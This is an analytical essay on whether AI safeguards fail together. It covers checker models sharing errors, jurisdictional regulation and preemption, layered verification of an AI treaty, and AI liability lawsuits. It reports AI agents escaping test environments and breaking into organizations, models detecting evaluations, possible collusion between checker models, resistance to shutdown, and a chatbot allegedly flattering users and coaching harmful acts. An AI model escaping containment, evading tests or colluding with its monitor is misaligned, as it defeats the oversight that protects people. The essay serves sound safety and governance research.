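*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that fits the checking problem better. Each model answers every question five times, which helps separate stable errors from occasional slips. The researchers then calculate how often both models give the same wrong answer, among all pairings in which at least one is wrong. Errors that one model makes and the other avoids therefore lower the rate.

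### What this means when one model checks another

Suppose a model answers some four-option questions incorrectly, and a checker approves any answer that matches its own. If the checker also gets half of those questions wrong, and its wrong answers match the model's 60% of the time, it approves 30% of the model's errors. If it picked its wrong answers at random, it would approve about 17%. The checker's 50% error rate is hypothetical, but the 60% match rate is the average that Kim and colleagues found on Helm.

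A checker from another company is therefore better than none, but far from independent. The safest course is to calibrate every combination of model and judge against known correct answers, as Kim and colleagues recommend. Such calibration is easy for exam questions but much harder for safety.

The measurements also come from tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models that make the same mistakes in chemistry might differ in how well they detect sabotage, especially if checking an action is easier than planning it. But none of these studies measures deliberate collusion, which could make a checker fail even when it can identify the right answer.

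### When a weaker method adds more

Dung and Mai's advice to favor methods with different failures amounts to a portfolio rule for research. If method A is already in use, the probability that A and a new method both fail is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(new method fails, given that A fails).

This formula depends on how often the new method fails in the cases that A has already missed, not on how often it fails overall.

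Suppose method A fails 10% of the time. Method B fails 5% of the time overall, but because it resembles A, it fails in 40% of the cases where A fails. Method C fails 30% of the time, independently of A. Adding B leaves a 4% chance that both methods fail, while adding C leaves a 3% chance. C is the better addition, even though it fails six times as often as B.

The advantage is small, however, and several changes would reverse it.

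| Change to the example | Chance that A and C both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 10% × 30% = 3% |
| C is even weaker and fails half the time | 10% × 50% = 5% |
| C shares a weakness with A that nobody had noticed | 10% × 45% = 4.5% |
| Developers use C only half the time because of its cost | 10% × (½ × 30% + ½ × 100%) = 6.5% |
| Adding C makes A less reliable | 14% × 30% = 4.2% |

All four changes are realistic. Cost is the main objection to Scientist AI, and in this example developers would have to use C at least 86% of the time for it to beat B. One method might also weaken another. Dung and Mai warn that combining representation engineering with training may teach a model to deceive more effectively. The rule also assumes that developers can use both methods at once. If C required them to give up A, the failure rate would be 30%. Scientist AI might have this problem because it involves a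 new way of training. Dung and Mai think only substantial experiments can show whether it fits with current methods.

Some evidence supports the rule. In Goel and colleagues' experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, with 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model gained more when its supervisor was less similar to it. Chen found that a diverse group of models beat a more correlated group of equal quality, but also that combining models rarely beat using the single best one, because it was hard to tell which model to trust on a given question. Safeguards avoid that difficulty if each can block an action by itself.

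The rule matters to funders as well as developers. Goel and colleagues suggest that grantmakers could compare how models behave after different safety treatments to see whether the projects they fund really differ. Dung and Mai add that some methods are worth developing as reserves. For example, if models began to resist being shut down, it would help to already have a training method that makes such resistance less likely.

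### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for technical safety research. The resulting agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), uses defense in depth to sort research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. In the 2026 edition, Casper and Mindermann add societal resilience as a fourth area, because growing misuse showed that prevention was not enough.

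Sorting research in this way produces several layers but does not make them independent. For example, risk assessment and the decision that relies on it form a single safeguard. One weakness can also affect several areas. The 2026 edition warns that some models can detect when they are being tested, which could undermine both the assessment of a model before release and later checks on it.

Several of its priorities would nevertheless make safeguards more independent, such as checking whether AI supervisors are trustworthy and using AI systems that pursue no goals as guardrails for those that do. Work on resilience, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, may help most because it can still limit harm after a model's safeguards have failed.

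The 2025 edition also calls for estimates of how likely each promising control strategy is to succeed. Tegmark and colleagues mention work on how reliable chains of oversight are when weaker systems supervise stronger ones. Such estimates would supply the individual failure rates in the formulas, but not the correlations between failures. The executive summary of the 2026 edition does not list measuring those correlations among its priorities. Researchers could start by running two safeguards on the same cases and publishing how often each fails and how often both fail together.

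## Can safeguards be spread across jurisdictions?

Companies choose most of their technical safety methods themselves and can stop using them. Laws are harder to escape. A *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable AI models, usually sells in many countries, so it has to satisfy several governments. One government may be captured, meaning it serves the industry it is supposed to regulate, and another may be slow or misjudge the danger. If their laws are separate enough, a failure by one government leaves the other governments' checks in place.

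### Polycentric governance

In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the word *polycentric* for a system with many centers of decision-making that are formally independent of each other. They were defending the overlapping local governments in American cities against reformers who wanted to merge them.

Elinor Ostrom tested the reformers' claim on police departments. Her team compared small independent departments in and around Indianapolis with the large city force in similar neighborhoods. Residents generally reported better service from the small ones. Later studies found that a few tasks, such as running a crime laboratory, worked better on a larger scale.

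Ostrom argued that cities, states and countries should act on climate change without waiting for a global treaty, partly because they could try different policies and learn from each other. She also listed the risks, including "leakage", in which polluters move to wherever the rules are weakest. In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp took up the question for AI, arguing that a single international body would be more efficient and carry more political weight, but might also be slow and brittle. They did not firmly support or oppose creating one, because so much depends on its design.

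This literature gives less reason to expect independence than it may seem to, because two formally independent legislatures can still pass the same flawed law. The governments Ostrom describes are also supposed to learn from each other, which can spread mistakes as well as good ideas.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The thresholds in the table count the mathematical operations used to train a model, which are a rough guide to how capable it is.

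| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Threshold | Power to stop a model | Enforcement in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations, or if the European Commission designates the model | Restriction, withdrawal or recall from the EU market | Powers in force since August; only information requests so far |
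| California | Companies training frontier models | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need yearly revenue above $500 million | None | In force; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Companies whose frontier models are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state | Same as California | None based on a model's danger | Starts in January 2027 |
| China | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | No computing threshold | Regulators review many services before launch and can order a suspension | In force since 2023 |
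| United Kingdom | Nobody, as there is no frontier AI law | None | None | A government institute tests models by agreement with developers |

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the most power over American developers. It applies to companies regardless of where they are headquartered, as The Next Web notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) places extra duties on developers of models with *systemic risk*, roughly those capable enough to cause harm across society. These developers must test and secure their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

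The Commission's AI Office can check a company's claims itself. Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, it can evaluate a model, bring in independent experts and request access to source code. *Article 93*, in the same edition, allows the Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

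So far the European Commission has mostly asked questions. The guidance on its *enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls compliance talks the "first tool of choice". The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Events that summer raised doubts about what the Act covers. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. The Act generally exempts models that a company is still using for research before release, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt the Act applies to these incidents. But Punto Informatico's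 *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who argues that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

Bloomberg reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the European Commission plans formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. Its sources are unnamed, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

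California's SB 53 is weaker but covers part of what the EU leaves out. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including use before release. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so the law makes a company's promises enforceable without ensuring that they are strong. Disclosure also prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, so in many cases SB 53 is at best part of a safeguard.

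New York's RAISE Act adds little to what California already requires. Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. New York also requires large developers to file a statement with a new state office before they develop or operate a frontier model there. The filing registers the company but does not require it to show that its models are safe.

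China's rules hardly check American developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. The rules extend regulation to more companies but don't add a second check on the same ones. If two laws each cover a different company, and either company could cause a catastrophe, avoiding one requires both laws to work.

### Weaknesses the laws have in common

The American thresholds are nearly all the same. Utah's failed frontier bill also used 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act uses 10²⁶, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If better algorithms let a company build a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, none of these thresholds would cover it. A start-up with billions in investment but no revenue would escape most of the duties in California and New York.

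EU law would still cover both cases. Its threshold is ten times lower than the one in the American laws, and *Article 51* also lets the European Commission designate a model based on its capabilities or impact. But the threshold is under review, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Raising it to 10²⁶ would match the American threshold, though the Commission could still designate models.

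California and New York also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It requires a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Hundreds of smaller attacks carried out with a model's help could therefore fall outside the definition in both states, even if their total harm were far greater.

Standards could make the laws more alike. Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which they can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Once official European standards exist, developers that follow them will be presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. California and New York require large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards and industry practice. If the same standard is adopted in all three jurisdictions, it will act as a shared specification,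 like the one behind the German reactor programs, and a danger it omits could go unaddressed in all of them.

Under *mutual recognition*, one government accepts compliance with another's rules in place of compliance with its own. California can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a company that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's reporting duty. New York's law has a similar clause. If both states designated the same federal rule, all three reporting systems would use the same definition of what to report.

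These clauses preserve some separation. In California, a company that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it also violates state law, so the state can still act if federal officials do not. The state must also withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer meets its conditions. This form of mutual recognition therefore merges the standards while keeping enforcement separate. SB 53's instructions for updating its definitions may do more to weaken independence. When a state department recommends changes to terms such as "frontier model", it must follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. A mistake in that definition could then spread to California.

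### The same company reports

All these governments depend heavily on what developers tell them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for the AI Act, said in November that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her saying that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Anthropic found its three break-ins only by reviewing more than 140,000 past test runs, a review apparently prompted by OpenAI's incident.

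A developer that doesn't know about an incident can't report it to anyone. Suppose a company misses or hides one incident in ten, and three regulators each fail to act on one in five of the reported ones, independently of each other. Then about 10.7% of incidents (10% + 90% × 0.2³) would lead to no action by any regulator. Adding three more regulators of the same kind would only reduce this to about 10.0%. If one of the original three could instead discover half the unreported incidents itself, and acted on them as reliably as on reported ones, the share would fall to about 6.7%.

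The EU's power to run its own evaluations could provide this kind of check, but it mostly helps with dangers that testing the model can reveal. If an agent escaped during one unusual training run, an outside tester might find no sign of it in the model. To detect such an escape, regulators would need access to the company's logs or another source, such as victims who report a break-in.

### The developers' home country

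Most frontier developers and most of their staff are in the United States. The EU can ban a model from its market, but the US government has direct authority over the people and many of the computers that produce it. A European recall could protect European users and might persuade a company to fix the model for everyone, but it would do little to stop thieves from copying the model from a data center in California.

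The Trump administration has also put pressure on state rules without a new law. Utah's frontier bill cleared a House committee without dissent in 2026, but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Colorado replaced its AI Act, which was broader than the frontier bills, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were challenging it in court and before any judge had ruled on the case. Neither example proves that federal pressure was decisive, but both show that a state safeguard can disappear without a court or Congress overriding it.

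The US government can also put pressure on European regulators. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg warns that formal investigations could increase the tension. The same administration might therefore weaken European and state checks at the same time, which would be a common-cause failure even though Europe and California have separate legislatures and courts.

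### Federal preemption

*Preemption* means federal law overrides state law on the same subject, so one act of Congress could remove several state safeguards at once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Since then, the administration has tried to do something similar by executive action. An order Trump signed in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some broadband funding to states with laws the administration considers "onerous". The Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the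 agency has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would settle much of the question by statute. Its original text would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

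Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan then proposed *floor preemption*, under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. By the end of the month she had not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

The damage from full preemption would depend on what replaced the state laws. Suppose California and New York each miss 40% of the cases in which a company breaks its own safety framework, and their misses have a correlation of 0.6 because their rules are so similar. By the formula for two correlated safeguards, 30.4% of cases would be missed by both states. A federal regulator that missed only 25% would be an improvement, even if it replaced them both.

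Keeping all three regulators would be better still. If the federal regulator's failures were independent of the states', only 7.6% of cases would get past all three. In practice the figure would be higher, since all three would read the same company documents, but it could not exceed 25% unless the regulators became less careful because others were watching. Under floor preemption, the states would keep this role only if their laws were strict enough to survive.

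The averages also don't show how long a political failure can last. A captured federal regulator might miss nearly every violation for four years, and during that time state regulators could be the only effective ones in the US. This seems to me the strongest reason to keep state enforcement even when federal rules are better.

### Which differences protect?

Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, argues for one consistent national standard. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he warns that conflicting state rules cost small businesses the most and could drive some services out of a state. He gives the example of online safety rules, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Companies are more likely to comply with rules that are clear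 and compatible.

This argument is weaker for frontier laws, which apply to a handful of companies and already resemble each other closely. Harmonization can also weaken the stricter law. When New York aligned its act with California's, it cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. However, Governor Kathy Hochul had a reasonable complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

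The case for harmonization is strongest where it closes loopholes. If any developer could cause a catastrophe, a company that moves to the least regulated place puts everyone at risk, much like Ostrom's polluters. A common minimum set of duties makes such moves less attractive, and governments can still add different checks of their own.

An added law is worth having if it would still work after some plausible event defeated the existing one. California's requirement that companies publish transparency reports meets this standard. The comparable EU disclosures go to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and an overworked official might ignore them, but outside researchers can read California's reports and raise the alarm. Confidential reports, however, can include details that would be dangerous to publish.

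Reporting deadlines help less. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The shorter deadline could matter in a fast-moving emergency, but both deadlines depend on the same company noticing the problem. New York's requirement to list a developer's offices and major owners helps find the people responsible, but is unlikely to reveal that a model is dangerous. Asking for the same risk assessment in a different format would only add paperwork.

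A state that wants to add protection could hire its own testers, or write a law that covers models based on what they can do as well as how much computing power was used to train them. Either would probably achieve more than another copy of California's law.

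## Can checks on an AI treaty be built to fail separately?

Regulators worry about companies that hide violations. Governments that sign a treaty limiting AI must also worry that another government will help its companies cheat. *Verification*, or checking that a party is keeping a rule or agreement, then has to work against an opponent with its own spies and police.

A 2025 design for verifying an AI treaty has six layers, which its designers call "largely independent". It covers AI projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. The designers intend each layer to be able to verify compliance on its own, so the design is a good case for testing whether several checks would fail separately.

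### Two goals and four ways to cheat

Under the design, states confidentially declare their large computing clusters and what they use them for. Inspectors then try to confirm that the declared computing follows the rules and that no large-scale computing is missing from the declarations.

A state could defeat the first goal by describing its work falsely, or by honestly declaring work that breaks the rules and hoping nobody notices. It could defeat the second by running secret work in a declared data center or by building a secret one. A sensible cheater picks whichever way inspectors are least likely to detect. If a layer catches three of the four ways 95% of the time but finds only 40% of secret data centers, its detection rate against such a cheater is closer to 40%. The layers therefore have to be independent for each way of cheating.

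### What the six layers observe

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. One of them, *secure boot*, lets a chip start only with approved system software, which can then record what model, data and code produced each result. Inspectors have to trust the companies that designed and made the chip, and those companies may belong to the state under inspection. Chip makers already sell versions of these features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. But the features would probably not stop a determined government. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such technology from Intel and AMD. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

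*Network taps* are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data moving between chips or servers. Inspectors compare the sample with what the declared work should have produced. Both sides must trust the taps, and inspectors must make sure that no data travels by another route. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most but require redesigned hardware, while taps between servers are easier to install and reveal less. When the design was published, nobody had fully worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

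*Analog sensors* measure physical signs of computing, such as power use and heat. Inspectors also re-run random parts of the declared work on chips they trust, then check whether the declared work explains all the time the chips were active. One version of this check uses the formula

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed efficiency).

Suppose a data center's chips were active for 10 million chip-hours, and the declared work accounts for all of them if the chips ran at 50% of peak speed. If the state has secretly reached 60%, the declared work took only 8.3 million chip-hours. The other 1.7 million are enough to use 1,000 chips for about ten weeks on undeclared work. Inspectors could assume 60% to prevent this, but then an honest state that only manages 50% could account for just 83% of its chip use and would appear to be cheating.

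The other three layers rely on people. *Whistleblower programs* let employees report violations confidentially. The designers suggest that all relevant staff regularly visit an office that inspectors control, so that a visit does not mark anyone as an informer. A large project has many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. Governments could set up such programs fairly quickly, but a state could limit secret work to a small, loyal group.

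*Interviews* may reveal a violation that nobody intended to report, because people who lie about the same events can contradict each other. Inspectors have long used interviews in other fields, but they can't be sure how often a well-prepared group would fool them.

*National intelligence agencies* can look for violations through informants, intercepted messages and hacking. They already exist and do not need the inspected state's permission. But their success is hard to predict, and other countries may be unable to check their evidence, so a country with weak agencies would have to trust a country with stronger ones.

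### What the layers share

The table lists what each layer needs in order to work. The entries come from comparing the designers' descriptions of the layers and are not the designers' own ratings.

| Needed | Chip features | Network taps | Analog sensors | Whistleblowers | Interviews | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data centers | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trusted computers to analyze secret data | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
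| Honest AI chip suppliers | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Records of where AI chips go | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Staff who know of the violation and reveal it | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Cooperation of the inspected state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Rules that really exclude dangerous models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The designers acknowledge some of this overlap, noting that all the technical methods need secure hardware and software. They also propose chips that block unauthorized work, which would make a secret data center useless. They count this as only a partial backup, because inspectors would first have to find the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, by other means.

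The designers also argue that the human layers make the technical ones harder to defeat. To fool a chip or a tap, a state needs engineers, and any of them might report it. If each accomplice independently had a 1% chance of talking, a plot with 20 people would have an 18% chance of leaking, and one with 100 people a 63% chance. A state that chose its accomplices carefully would do better, but the effect is real and could make the two kinds of layer fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

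Even so, the comparison suggests that the design contains about three separate checks on secret data centers, not six. The three technical layers all depend on tracking chips, whistleblowers and interviews depend on the same staff, and intelligence agencies can work without either. Suppose each technical layer misses 20% of secret data centers and each human layer misses 50%. Six independent layers would miss 0.1%. If the technical layers always fail together, and so do whistleblowers and interviews, the six layers would miss 5% (20% × 50% × 50%).

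The last row of the table affects every layer because they all check against the same specification, the treaty's rules. If those rules permit a dangerous model, all six layers could correctly show that a state building it is complying.

### The Oxford and MIRI reports

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) concentrates on two technical methods of verification. One uses confidential-computing features in existing chips, which let two parties run a computation without seeing each other's data. The other uses networking hardware to record all traffic. Both produce *cryptographic commitments*, short strings that let a state prove later that it has not changed the underlying data. The state then reveals the data inside a neutral data center that both sides have built and inspected. A program there checks the data against the rules and releases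 only the result.

Harack and colleagues describe the two routes as independent mechanisms with "different roots of trust". This is accurate for the recording stage, because a flaw in the chips would not necessarily affect the network hardware. But both routes use the neutral data center and require hardware inspections and very strong security. A spy who corrupted the checking program at the data center could defeat both routes. Using two neutral centers with different builders and software would make the routes more independent, but would also double the number of places where secrets could leak.

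The Oxford group considers personnel methods less suitable than technical ones for supporting an agreement on their own, whereas the six-layer design includes three personnel methods as full layers. The group also thinks intelligence agencies are of limited use for checking the details of another state's computing, but valuable for finding undeclared sites. It suggests that separate verification devices might take as little as several months of focused work, while new chip features would take several years to spread. It expects verification of data centers to be possible within a few years, given serious effort.

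The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. Its *Summary*, from March 2026, describes two ways to track chips, and the two methods could fail for different reasons. Inspectors could count chips at data centers, which needs a state's permission but almost no new technology. Alternatively, chips could report their location by exchanging signals with several servers, since the delay shows roughly how far a chip is from each server. This avoids regular visits, but a skilled attacker could extract a chip's secret key and fake its location.

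MIRI also warns that watching only large data centers would encourage cheaters to spread training across many small ones. This possibility is one of the Oxford group's starting assumptions. Aaron Scher worked on both reports, so their advice is not entirely independent. MIRI adds that in 2026 AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them, which makes the shared dependence on good rules more worrying.

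### A network tap that needs less trust

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device intended to remove one of the shared dependencies. The device would sit between a data center and the outside world, compute a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of all the information passing through, and send only the fingerprints to inspectors. Inspectors could later pick some of these at random and require the state to submit the original data to a secure facility for checking.

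Normally both sides would need to trust the processor that computes the fingerprints. In this design, passive optical splitters give the inspected state a copy of everything sent to inspectors, so it can confirm that no secrets are leaving. The device would also rewrite parts of the traffic and alter its timing, because a state could hide messages in either. Both sides would help generate the random numbers for this, so neither could choose them.

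The random checks are efficient against widespread cheating. If a share f of the records is false, k checks find at least one false record with probability

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks will find at least one false record 96% of the time, however much traffic there is. That falls to 3% if only one record in 100,000 is false. A state that needs to smuggle out only a small file would therefore be much more likely to escape detection.

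Cankaya and colleagues propose a system that needs no jointly trusted processor in the tap, but it still requires physical monitoring of the site and a trusted facility for analysis. It also does not address secret data centers. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, so the paper specifies a design but does not test a working system.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals depend on mechanisms, such as reliable metering inside chips, that do not yet exist in a form good enough for governance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies methods of verification and enforcement by technical feasibility, but leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. Those obstacles matter here because a refusal to cooperate could disable several layers at once.

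### Unclear evidence and abuse

More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of six layers wrongly raised suspicion in 2% of inspection periods, independently of the others, an honest state would face at least one false alarm in about 11% of periods. The designers therefore propose responses that get tougher in steps. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site or staff more closely. If doubt remained, they could demand more intrusive checks or ask the state to switch off some of its clusters during the investigation. Other states could also impose partial penalties to stop a cheater from committing many small violations while keeping each one ambiguous.

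Closer investigation also depends on cooperation, and a state that blocked the original check may block the follow-up. Switching off clusters is expensive, and if the state turned out to be honest, the shutdown would have been a response to a false alarm.

States might also abuse verification. A sensor could contain a hidden transmitter, and a country that controlled the licenses for compliance-locked chips could shut down a rival's data centers. The designers suggest limiting what devices can transmit and requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They advise against developing better lie detectors for interviews because governments could easily misuse them.

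Another precaution makes independence harder to achieve. To reassure everyone that the devices are not spying, all parties would use the same simple, open and jointly inspected designs. More people would look for flaws, but any flaw they missed would be present in every data center. Approving two designs from separate teams would reduce this risk, though each party would have twice as much to inspect.

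### Which layers are furthest apart

Chip tracking and national intelligence make the best pair of checks for finding secret data centers. A state that hid a building from spies might still have to explain missing chips, and an informant could expose a state that falsified its chip records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* similarly separates methods that need little or no access from those that need the suspected state's approval. Nuclear inspection gives this pairing some support, because the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. However, the two checks are not completely separate, because stronger computer security protects the technical checks from tampering but also makes it harder for foreign agencies to hack into a data center and see what it is doing.

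For secret work inside a declared data center, network taps and whistleblowers are less likely to fail together than any two technical layers. A tap can still pick up the data if the work is confined to a small, loyal team, and employees can still report the work if the tap is faulty. Whistleblowers and interviews are much less independent of each other, because both lose value if a state hides the work from its staff, or if AI systems take over so much of the research that few people know what is happening.

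Taps and sensors are likely to fail together if inspectors lose access to the site or if someone compromises the trusted computers that analyze their data. A loss of access would be obvious, and other governments could respond to it. Compromised computers are more dangerous because they could keep reporting that everything is in order.

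## Do courts and insurers fail differently from regulators?

Regulators and treaty inspectors work for governments, so both can fail when a government loses interest or gives in to pressure. Courts and insurers give AI developers other reasons to be careful. An injured person can sue without an agency's permission, and an insurer can refuse to cover a risk. But both checks weaken as the possible harm grows beyond ordinary size.

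### How a lawsuit restrains a developer

Most suits over harm from AI rely on consumer-protection law or on *tort law*, which lets people recover money from whoever wrongfully injured them. A tort claim usually requires harm that has already happened, not just exposure to a risk, and some courts accept only certain kinds of injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a December 2025 ruling against people who blamed the betting company DraftKings for their addiction. The judge held that product liability claims in New York require a physical injury.

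Someone then has to sue. This can be the injured person, the family of someone who died, or a state attorney general (the state's chief lawyer).

The plaintiff next has to show that the developer did something wrong. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the developer had a duty to take reasonable care and failed to do so. In a product liability claim, the plaintiff argues that the product had a defective design or lacked proper warnings. The petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) makes a product liability argument about ChatGPT, alleging that features such as lasting memory and constant flattery made users psychologically dependent. In another case, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026).

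A developer's own documents can help prove a defect. One family is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached their daughter, who had epilepsy, to stop taking her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that their lawyers point to OpenAI's published rules for its models, which forbid reproducing copyrighted text but treat medical advice less strictly. The lawyers argue that this shows OpenAI knew how to build the protection she needed. The claims remain unproven.

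Causation is often the hardest thing for a plaintiff to prove. The plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the wrong and that the two are closely enough linked. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a couple blame ChatGPT for their 16-year-old son's suicide. OpenAI responds that his own misuse of the product caused or contributed to his death, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

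If the claim survives the early motions, each side must hand over relevant evidence in a stage called *discovery*. A plaintiff who wins can receive damages, and the court can issue an *injunction*, an order to do or stop doing something. In New Mexico's case against Meta over harm to children on social media, a jury awarded $375 million and the judge added more than $500 million. The judge also ordered changes to Meta's products (Los Angeles Times, *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence*, 2026). Meta is appealing.

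None of this requires a new law or a willing regulator. Judges developed most of tort law case by case, and state consumer laws already cover false claims about safety. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October without waiting for federal AI rules. A regulator can also leave a worrying report unread, but a court must rule on a properly filed claim, even if only to dismiss it.

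### What the AI cases have decided

| Case | Alleged harm | Status in early December 2026 | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A teenager's suicide | Settled | Claims over design and warnings could proceed |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, including *Raine* | Suicides, delusions and a killing | Pending before one judge in San Francisco | Twelve cases should proceed together |
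| Soelberg estate v. OpenAI | A murder-suicide | Pending in federal court | The suit can continue beside a state case over the same events |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | A Canadian school shooting that killed eight people | Pending in federal court | Most of the shooter's chat logs must become public |
| Florida State University suits | A shooting that killed two people | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them | Nothing on the amended claims |
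| Stalking victim v. OpenAI | Harassment and threats | Temporary order issued in April | OpenAI had to keep the alleged stalker's account blocked |
| Suits by Florida, Texas and eight other states | False claims of safety and harm to consumers | Filed between June and October | Nothing on fault |

None of these cases has produced a verdict on whether an AI model was defective. *Garcia* came closest to setting a precedent. In May 2025, the judge let most claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as free speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

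Lawyers disagree about how much that ruling settled. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the judge as treating the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq describes the question as still open. The decision was an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it. The settlement then ended the case before the claims went to trial.

The Tumbler Ridge suits concern what a developer must do when it learns of a danger. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed the shooter's account in June 2025 for violent content but did not tell the police. The company says the conversations did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. It also argues that it should not have the same duty to warn as a psychotherapist (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian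 Shooting Suits*). A win for the plaintiffs on this point would give developers a reason to act on warning signs that no regulator has seen.

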